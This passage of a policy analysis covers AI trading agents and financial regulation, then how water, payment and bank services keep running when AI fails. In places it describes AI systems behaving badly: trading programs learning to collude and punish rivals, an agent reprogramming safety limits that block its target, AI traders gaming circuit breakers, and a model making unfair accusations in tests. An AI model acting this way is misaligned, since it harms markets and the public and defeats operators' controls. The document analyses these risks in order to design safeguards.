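If an agent orders 10,000 shares when its owner wanted 1,000, the owner is responsible for the trade under a United Nations model law on automated contracting, unless the seller knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Countries can choose whether to adopt this law. Punishing the owner for manipulation is harder than deciding who pays for an unwanted trade. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for human agents and machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the owner took.

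This standard could reward firms for not testing whether their trading programs punish rivals. A firm that skips the test can say it did not foresee any collusion, while a firm that runs it creates evidence against itself. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating certain tests as a minimum precaution. Published experiments have also made collusion by learning programs easier to foresee than it was ten years ago.

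Britain already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a financial firm's business, but the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review warned that regulators might struggle to find "a de facto responsible party" when AI makes the decisions. Requiring a manager to approve every large trade would make someone responsible without giving them control if, as Brunnermeier argues, managers will blindly approve trades they cannot understand.

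Reed and colleagues would hold the firm using the AI primarily responsible and give its suppliers a share of responsibility that reflects what they knew and could have prevented. Brunnermeier suggests a tougher approach to collusion, in which regulators could base liability on the outcome and make firms prove their innocence. This would close the gap for programs that hold back orders together, but it could also punish firms whose programs were unlucky, like the over-pruned learners. A fairer version might let a firm clear itself with a regret audit, although these audits are harder to run on an exchange.

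### Controls on orders and trading

Market operators can make some misconduct harder without proving anything about agreement or intent.

A broker's software can check each order before it reaches the market and reject any that is too large, too far from the current price or beyond the firm's credit limit. This stops runaway programs and crude attempts to move a price with a few huge orders. The checks add a tiny delay, and tight limits also block some legitimate trades.

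An accident at Citigroup in 2022 is good evidence for strict limits on orders, because a hard block worked much better than a warning. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader overrode a warning about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Neither blocks nor warnings would stop trading programs that collude by trading less, because their orders are too small to trigger these controls.

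If every order carries a registered code identifying the AI agent and its owner, an exchange can stop one owner's agents from trading with each other to create false activity, and a regulator can ban an agent after misconduct. The software would be fairly cheap, but Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the infrastructure still missing.

Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer could evade a ban by changing 1% of a model's parameters and releasing it under a new name. The register should therefore tie each agent to a legally responsible company, which is harder to replace than a model. European investment firms already use a 20-character code to identify companies in their trades. The codes should stay hidden from other traders, who could use them to identify and punish a rival that stops colluding. No study has measured how much misconduct agent registration prevents.

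A position limit caps how much one trader may hold, which makes it harder to corner a market or start a bubble. In the earlier bubble example, two speculators bought 100 shares each and pushed the price up by $2. If each could hold only 40 shares, the price would rise by 80 cents, assuming the same impact per share, and that may be too little to attract trend followers. But five colluding speculators could still buy 200 shares between them and raise the price by $2. The limit therefore needs to cover accounts that act together, which again raises the problem of proving that they do.

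Position limits can stop an airline or farmer from hedging a real risk, so regulators usually exempt such hedging. The effect of limits is hard to separate from that of other measures. In January 1980, as the Hunt brothers accumulated silver, New York's Comex exchange restricted positions and then allowed only trades that reduced them. Silver fell from about $50 an ounce to under $11 by late March, but tighter credit also contributed.

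Most exchanges match orders continuously. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and trades them all at one price, so speed matters less. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races between fast traders on the London Stock Exchange and estimated in 2022 that eliminating them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Batch auctions make investors wait briefly to trade, and related markets may move in the meantime.

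Brunnermeier also recommends batch auctions against collusion, along with random clearing times and less detailed public data. These would make it harder for colluders to see which of them cheated and would slow retaliation. There is good evidence that publishing too much detail helps cartels. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, and Svend Albæk and colleagues found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year.

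But batching alone does not prevent collusion. In the Kyle-type market that Dou and colleagues simulated, the market maker set one price for all the collected orders, essentially a batch auction, and the learners still colluded. Blurring the public data could make punishment harder but encourage over-pruning instead.

Circuit breakers pause trading after a large fall or rise. They interrupt selling that triggers more selling, as the five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash, but they do little about slow manipulation. They also stop people who need cash from selling. On one day in August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

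A badly designed circuit breaker can speed up a fall because investors rush to sell before it closes the market, which is known as the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. American breakers halted the whole market four times in March 2020 without a similar breakdown, though nobody can say how far prices would have fallen otherwise.

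**Kill switches.** EU rules require an investment firm to have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The need for one was clear in August 2012, when faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it, losing the firm more than $460 million. Using the switch may leave a firm with an unfinished trade, such as shares it has bought but not yet hedged. A switch that turned off every firm's AI traders would be much more drastic, and no regulator has ever used one.

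### Brunnermeier's case for separate markets

Halts and kill switches rely on people to work out what is going wrong and take over. Brunnermeier's concept of asymmetric understanding is a reason to doubt that they can.

Economists usually assume that people know different facts but can describe the world in the same terms. A used-car buyer may not know whether the engine is faulty, but knows what a faulty engine is, so an inspection or warranty can help. Under asymmetric understanding, an AI trader can predict how people will respond, but people systematically misread the AI because nobody can translate its decision rule into terms they use.

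Brunnermeier defines a person as understanding a matter, relative to a given question, if adding more correct detail would not change the answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seven decades before a scientist explained in 1971 how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. By this definition, society understood aspirin before 1971, partly because aspirin does not adapt to doctors' predictions, whereas an AI trader may adapt to any rule that people devise for predicting it.

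Brunnermeier's most frequent example is a 2016 match of Go, an ancient board game, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake. Once they saw its value, the asymmetry between them and the program disappeared. Brunnermeier expects AI to have an advantage in understanding people because it trains on so much of what they have written. But a program that is hard to explain does not always create an asymmetry. A program that trades erratically understands nothing, and two AI traders may fail to understand each other.

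People who cannot tell why a price has fallen will hesitate to buy, so the market loses some of the traders who would normally slow the fall. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to understand events. But a sufficiently capable AI trader could exploit circuit breakers by selling harder as a halt approached, triggering a halt to trap its rivals, or preparing a position for the auction that reopens trading.

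He objects to a general kill switch because computerised market makers supply most liquidity. Turning them off would leave hedges unfinished, trigger demands for extra collateral and remove many of the buyers. If no human traders could replace them, using the switch might do more harm than the fault. He therefore calls the switch an illusion once society depends on AI trading.

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to divide the market in advance, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, the regulator could switch it off and temporarily let its essential trades into the slow one. He compares the division to watertight compartments in a ship. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice. On ordinary days, however, dividing buyers and sellers between venues would leave investors with less liquidity and less sharing of risk.

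The slow venue might be too small when people needed it. If it handled 10% of trading and half the remaining 90% moved there in a crisis, it would have five and a half times its usual business. Its prices would also depend on the fast venue, since people trading in the slow one would see a crash there and adjust their own bids. And somebody would have to check that human traders were not typing in an AI's orders.

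Some evidence suggests that people improve a computerised market. The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor in March 2020 because of Covid. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch compared shares that relied on the floor with others and found that the closure increased trading costs, volatility and pricing errors. Because the floor traders had worked in the same market as the algorithms, the study is better evidence for keeping human expertise than for putting people in a separate venue.

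### What the Bank of England might do with halts

The Bank of England is more open to market-wide halts, though it has not decided to introduce them. In the June speech described earlier, Breeden said the Bank could use its simulations of AI trading to explore whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The Bank could also use them to test whether agents' objectives can include public policy goals. Seers (2026) calls the halts "under consideration" and presents the speech as a shift after years of officials saying existing rules were enough.

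Breeden and Brunnermeier worry partly about different failures. A halt should work reasonably well against a faulty model that keeps selling, because the model does not adjust its trading in anticipation of the halt. It is less reliable against the capable strategist in Brunnermeier's argument. Today's risks look closer to the faulty model, and fixed selling rules caused most of the damage in Kohli's simulations. But Dou's speculator programs learned to prepare several steps ahead, and such programs could plan around an announced halt.

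The Bank could test this by training the same agents in two simulated markets, one of which halts after a 7% fall. If agents in that market sold faster as the fall approached 7%, the magnet effect would apply to AI traders too. A random threshold might weaken the effect. With a fixed limit of 7%, a trader who sees prices down 6.9% knows that another 0.1-point fall will stop the market. If the exchange secretly picks a random limit between 6% and 8%, the same 0.1-point fall has only about a 9% chance of triggering a halt. But honest investors would also be unable to predict when trading will stop.

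### Turning cartel members against each other

Competition authorities often break human cartels by offering leniency to the first member to confess, which makes each member worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

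Idowu and colleagues propose the same race to report for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and later ones would receive less leniency. A platform could also run dedicated whistleblower agents. No published experiment appears to have tested whether leniency works on AI agents, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would.

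A Q-learner stores only a table of scores, so it has no agreement to confess. A language model can write a confession, but Brunnermeier calls AI systems' accounts of themselves "cheap talk" because their incentives don't make telling the truth the best choice. If reporting earns a reward, an agent may also accuse rivals unfairly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine tests. A platform would have to check every accusation against order records and reruns before rewarding it.

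Penalties have better experimental support. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues, in which Q-learners ran competing platforms and reliably learned to collude. Adding a penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion sharply, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. But the researchers put the penalty into the learning rule. A real fine arrives years later, and a trading program will not learn from it unless its owner builds the expected cost into its reward. If collusion gains a fund £10 million and regulators catch one case in five, the fine must exceed £50 million before a profit-seeking owner has a reason to train the program not to collude.

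Two other remedies for human cartels, limiting price signals and adding competitors, do not require an agent to confess or understand a fine. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they were not committed to, because rivals could use the announcements as signals. In France, the three established mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. More competitors should also help against AI traders, as they did in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

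Leniency is more promising for the people behind the agents. A fund that tested its own trading agent, found it punishing rivals and reported this first could receive immunity, which would give firms a reason to run such tests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But an engineer who reported that two firms' programs had learned to hold back orders together would probably receive nothing, because the regulator could not collect a penalty for conduct that is still legal.

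## Keeping essential services running when AI fails

Operators need a way to keep supplying water or processing payments when their AI stops working or someone switches it off. Pendleton and colleagues base their recommendations for American infrastructure on engineers' long experience with equipment failures. They want operators and governments to apply to AI the practices that made other new technologies safer to adopt. In January 2024 they warned about the concentration of services in a few cloud companies, and they see several large cloud outages since then as confirmation.

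The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies on AI in operational technology is close to a working manual. According to Utility Dive, its four principles are to be generally aware of the risks, assess whether the job needs AI, govern the models, and have operational fail-safes. An operator needs several kinds of fail-safe because each covers failures the others miss.

### Limits that the AI cannot change

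The simplest protection is a device that keeps the AI within safe bounds and shares none of the AI's software, sensors or network. At the water plant, a separate controller could hold the chlorine dose between a fixed minimum and maximum, regardless of the model's output. To change those limits, someone would have to visit the plant and turn a key.

Some industrial safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming, and keeping it locked is worth the inconvenience. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. The controllers had such a switch, but staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. An AI agent with wide access to a plant's network could make the same kind of change, either by mistake or because a safety limit kept it from meeting its target.

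Fixed limits don't catch errors that fall inside them. Suppose the river water needs 10 to 60 milligrams of coagulant per litre, depending on the weather, and the limits are set to that range. A model that doses 15 during a storm, when the water needs 45, stays within the limits. To catch that mistake, the second controller has to monitor the treated water as well as the dose.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design for this in 2001, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly tested one takes over if the system gets close to the point where the simple controller could no longer rescue it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls use the older, simpler design of the 747. At the water plant, suppose the simple controller needs 40 minutes to clear cloudy water, and badly treated water would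 reach customers 60 minutes after the first mistake. The simple controller would have to take over within 20 minutes of that mistake, and waiting until the water broke the legal limit would be too late.

Many safety devices protect equipment by shutting it down, as happened at power plants in the Iberian blackout, but this does not keep the service running. The water plant can close its outlet and draw on its tanks for twelve hours, but after that it needs another way to treat water.

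### Practising without the AI

Shelby writes that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In Shelby's scheme, an operator sorts its AI systems by whether, if it lost them, it could switch to another model, fall back on a slower method such as a manual process, or do neither. Shelby calls systems in the last group irreducible. A bank that replaces its rule-based program for monitoring payments with a model, and then deletes the old program, has probably made the model irreducible, even if its records still list manual review as the backup. A bank that puts a chatbot in front of a staffed call centre is in a better position, as long as it doesn't start cutting the call centre.

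Staffing is easy to get wrong. The company with one technician watching five plants employs five technicians, because keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people. In an emergency they could work twelve-hour shifts with no days off, and each plant would then need two of them to run it by hand. The company would need ten technicians to run all five plants, and it has enough for only two plants. Drills at one plant at a time will all succeed, so they won't reveal the shortage. To find it, the company has to switch the model off at all five plants at once, because a real fault in the model would affect them all together.

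The company should also hold some drills during storms and others without warning. It can reduce the danger to customers by leaving the model running in the background, so that a supervisor can see its recommendations but they don't reach the pumps. The supervisor can then step in if the operator gets into trouble, and the company learns how far the operator's doses differ from the model's. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged similar practice in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights after finding an increase in handling errors.

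### A rollout that can be undone

A careful operator first has the model make recommendations, without acting on them, and compares them with what the staff did. The operator then lets the model control one plant, with the old controller still connected, and adds more plants later.

The trial has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault appears on 1% of days at any plant. A 30-day trial at one plant has a 74% chance of missing it, and a 30-day trial at five plants has a 22% chance. If the fault appears only in storm water, a trial in a dry summer will miss it however many plants take part. The operator should therefore end a trial once the model has run in the conditions that worry the engineers, whatever the original schedule was.

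After its faulty update of July 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Returning to an earlier version is harder with hosted AI models, because suppliers retire old versions, and the one an operator tested may no longer be available. The operator can ask for a contract that keeps the old version available for a fixed period, or run the model on its own computers.

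Small changes at a plant can also prevent it from returning to its old controller. New sensors may send readings that the old controller can't interpret, or a technician may reuse one of its cables. An operator that switches back once as a test, before removing any of the old equipment, will find such problems while they are cheap to fix.

### What a second supplier adds

Suppose two AI suppliers each fail on 1% of days, and an operator can switch between them instantly. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of days, which is once in 27 years. If the failures tend to coincide, the chance is

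p<sup>2</sup> + cp(1 − p),

where p is each supplier's failure rate and c is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always together. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.3, this is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%. Both suppliers then fail roughly thirty times as often as the operator would expect from multiplying 1% by 1%.

| Correlation | Days on which both fail | How often |
|---|---|---|
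| 0 | 0.01% | Once in 27 years |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | Once in 2.5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | Once in 11 months |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | Once in 5 to 6 months |
| 1 | 1% | Once in 100 days |

If the two suppliers' failures have a correlation of 0.3, having the second supplier still reduces the time without AI from 3.65 days a year to 1.1. But when the first supplier fails, there is a 31% chance that the second is down too.

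A manual fallback can prevent more outages than that second supplier even if it is much less reliable, because a data-centre fault does not affect the people on shift. If staff fail to take over one time in ten, the plant loses service on 0.1% of days, a third of the figure with two suppliers. An operator with both protections would lose service about once in nine years. Any manual fallback that fails less than 31% of the time does better than the second supplier. Nine successful drills in a row would show with 95% confidence that a fallback meets this threshold, provided the drills were as hard as real emergencies. These figures somewhat understate the risk, since a storm that causes the model to fail may also overwhelm the staff.

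Nobody has published the correlation between outages at the suppliers that utilities and banks use, but there is more evidence about wrong answers. In the study by Elliot Kim and colleagues described earlier, when two models both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An operator that runs two models side by side and treats disagreement as a warning would get no warning in those cases. The 60% figure can't go into the formula, which requires how often both models are wrong.

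In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how alike different models' mistakes were, adjusting for the fact that highly accurate models agree on most answers anyway. They found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. If this continues, an operator that buys models from two leading developers will have less protection each year against both making the same error. However, answers to test questions are only a rough guide to how models behave in a control room.

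Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across one million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, largely because many of the students found the same cases hard. An operator therefore gets more protection from a backup that works on a different principle. A program that doses in proportion to river flow is cruder than either AI model, but it is unlikely to share their errors.

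Households face the same problem. In December 2026, Britain's AI minister advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). Six weeks earlier, customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut had all reported problems during one Google Cloud outage (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). Someone with accounts at two of those banks might have had trouble with both.

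### Can people still take over?

The main objection to manual fallbacks is that people who no longer run a system can't take it over in an emergency. Bainbridge's account of fading skills supports this objection in theory. The evidence from real failures is more mixed, though most of them involved ordinary computers rather than AI.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly things can go when people have to take over from automation. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew pulled the nose up and never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

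In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Electricity workers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and most customers had power again within six hours. The power companies then ran parts of their networks without normal automatic control for months. They could do this because they still had breakers that a person could operate and crews who knew the substations.

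After a ransomware attack in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept its smelters producing almost normally with more manual work, but its division that shapes aluminium into parts ran at about half capacity in the first days.

Keeping a service open may not be enough. American hospitals have procedures for working on paper when computers fail, but Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay found that the number of patients fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. If the lowest acceptable level of service includes a normal death rate, these hospitals depended on their computers by the test set out at the beginning.

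Drills support the view that time matters. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car, even though nothing dangerous was happening. In 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA had utility engineers restart a small, real grid on Plum Island, New York, while hackers attacked it. The engineers restored power over several days, though the attacks undid some of their work.

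These cases suggest that human takeover is a reasonable fallback when staff have hours to act and still practise the work, but a poor one when they have only seconds. An exchange or a power grid therefore needs a simple automatic backup for the first minutes, before people take over. The evidence is less reassuring about the future, because the Ukrainian crews had done manual switching as part of their jobs, while an operator that has run on AI for ten years might have no staff who have done it. No published drill appears to have tested such an operator.

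Managers must also be willing to use the fallback. In October 2014 the Bank of England's system for settling large payments failed for most of a working day. The Bank had adopted a fallback system earlier that year but chose to repair the main one. Continuing a repair can seem reasonable at each moment, because it always seems about to succeed, and still lead to a long outage. A rule set in advance, such as switching after two hours, would take some of the pressure off the person in charge.

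### What the law requires in December 2026

Shelby divides the relevant rules into those about whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented, and those about whether a service survives a failure. A bank can satisfy all the rules of the first kind while running a vital service on one supplier's model with no fallback.

| Law | Applies from | Covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | December 2027, under a postponement agreed in May 2026 | Safety-related AI in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Suppliers have no duty to keep a model available |
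| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | January 2025 | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Utilities and hospitals |
| UK operational resilience rules | Fully since 2025 | Important services of banks, insurers and other financial firms | Models that keep running but get worse |
| UK critical third parties regime | First designations in July 2026 | Certain services that nine suppliers provide to finance | No specialist AI developer among the nine |

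The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make their systems robust, which can include backup plans. Operators will have to assign trained people to oversee the systems. These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shelby noted in July that the change still needed formal adoption.

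The Act covers AI used as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. Its preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, that excludes the AI a service depends on most. The dosing model might still qualify, because the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health. Developers will also have to report incidents that cause "serious and irreversible" disruption to critical infrastructure. A twelve-hour loss of water might not count, because the company could reverse it.

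Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology, so the firm using it must manage its risks, test its resilience and report major incidents. European supervisors can also directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

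**British firms.** Britain's operational resilience rules come closest to the test of dependence. They require a firm to name its important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible event. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, payments are the only services for which its Financial Policy Committee has set its own expectation of how fast they should recover.

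A limit measured in hours cannot detect when a model still answers on time but its answers get worse. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how much error counts as a failure. For example, a lender could run the same 200 old loan applications through its model every morning and return to its previous method if more than ten scores changed. This test would detect only changes in the model, so the lender would also have to compare new applicants with past ones to detect changes in who is applying.

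The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By April, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was complaining that the powers were "sitting unused", Insurance Journal reports.

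The first designations took effect on 13 July and covered the British or European businesses of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to AI models, so some AI could fall under the regime indirectly. But oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, and the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* does not list them.

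This gap is large because outside suppliers provide AI for 53% of the systems that British financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The government may reasonably want to see how the regime works before extending it, and it expects the list to stay short.

Designated suppliers must assess their own compliance every year and meet regulators to discuss the main risks, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. From 2027, financial firms must report more about the suppliers they use. If those reports name the underlying model, regulators will be able to see for the first time how many banks would lose service at once if that model failed. Regulators are still consulting on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek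 views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

Designating a supplier does not relieve banks of responsibility for its failures, although Reed and colleagues show that banks often can't see the risks their suppliers create. Designation also does not prevent outages. Google Cloud failed in October, after three months under the regime.

### A minimum service for a failed bank

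The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) raises the possibility of requiring "enhanced response and recovery options" for the systems that matter most to financial stability. One example is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank reinstalls everything on blank computers kept apart from the network that failed. Another is a "stand-in facility", which provides a minimum level of service while the bank recovers.

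Card networks already do something similar on a small scale. When a bank's computers don't respond, Visa or Mastercard can approve a payment for it within limits the bank has set. A broader facility might let customers withdraw a little cash and receive their wages. It would probably have to work from the previous night's balances, so its figures would not include what people had spent that morning. If a million customers could each take out £100 a day and 1% of them no longer had the money, the bank would risk £1 million a day, a modest amount for making sure its customers could buy food.

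The Bank does not specify who would run the facility, which could belong to the failed bank, the whole industry, or a rival that temporarily took over the basic functions. Ukraine has tried a limited form of cooperation between rival banks since late 2022. Selected branches with generators and backup communications stay open during blackouts, and customers can use other banks' cash machines. Taking over a failed bank's basic functions would be harder, because the rival would need up-to-date account data, spare staff and some assurance about who pays for mistakes. The failed bank might also worry that its customers would not return.

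The Bank's proposal is mainly a response to AI-assisted cyberattacks, but a stand-in would also help if a bank lost its AI supplier, as long as the stand-in did not use the same supplier. Payments would still need some protection from fraud, so the stand-in might apply fixed rules, such as refusing any large transfer to a new account.

Few countries seem ready for a long payments failure. Of 25 central banks that answered a survey, 92% reported that ways to pay offline were either limited or missing altogether (Tronco, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, 2026). British regulators proposed guidance in November on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks (Investment Week, *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise*, 2026), but guidance alone will not create a shared facility.

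### Whether the United States should designate AI

The United States is debating a broader designation that would make the AI industry its own critical infrastructure sector. ARI (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI qualifies under criteria from CISA. These include whether disruption of the sector would do debilitating harm, whether existing rules fail to manage its risks, and whether it would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

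The practical argument for designation is that it would give the industry federal resources for security and one agency to coordinate that security. ARI wants that agency to be CISA. An attack on a model developer or a data centre could spread to many industries, each of which now deals with a different part of the government.

Choosing the agency could cause trouble because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, as SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out. ARI's definition of the sector is very broad, covering models, data centres and specialised hardware. Information technology is already a designated sector, so a new AI sector would overlap with it.

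Designation could protect established companies too. The largest developers would probably dominate the councils through which an industry advises the government, and they could press for security standards that smaller rivals can't afford. A company designated as critical may also expect the government to rescue it if it runs out of money, so investors may lend to it at lower interest rates. British regulators have tried to limit such effects. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation.

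The US government set a useful precedent in January 2017 when it designated election systems as critical infrastructure, over objections from state officials who feared federal control. Many states later used the security scans and shared warnings that came with the designation. In early 2025 CISA stopped funding the centre that had shared those warnings. Designation had helped states, but that help depended on each year's budget and politics.

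The case for designating AI is reasonable but modest. Designation could help suppliers resist attacks and would give operators someone to call during a large outage, but it would not require a water company to keep a manual control panel or train anyone to use it. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four meetings with nearly 70 participants, focuses more on operators and asks Congress and the administration to make operational resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The group's members sell security products and would gain from spending on resilience, but small operators need the money. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* lists differences in resources among its main findings, and designation alone would not enable a town with one technician to pay for ten operators.
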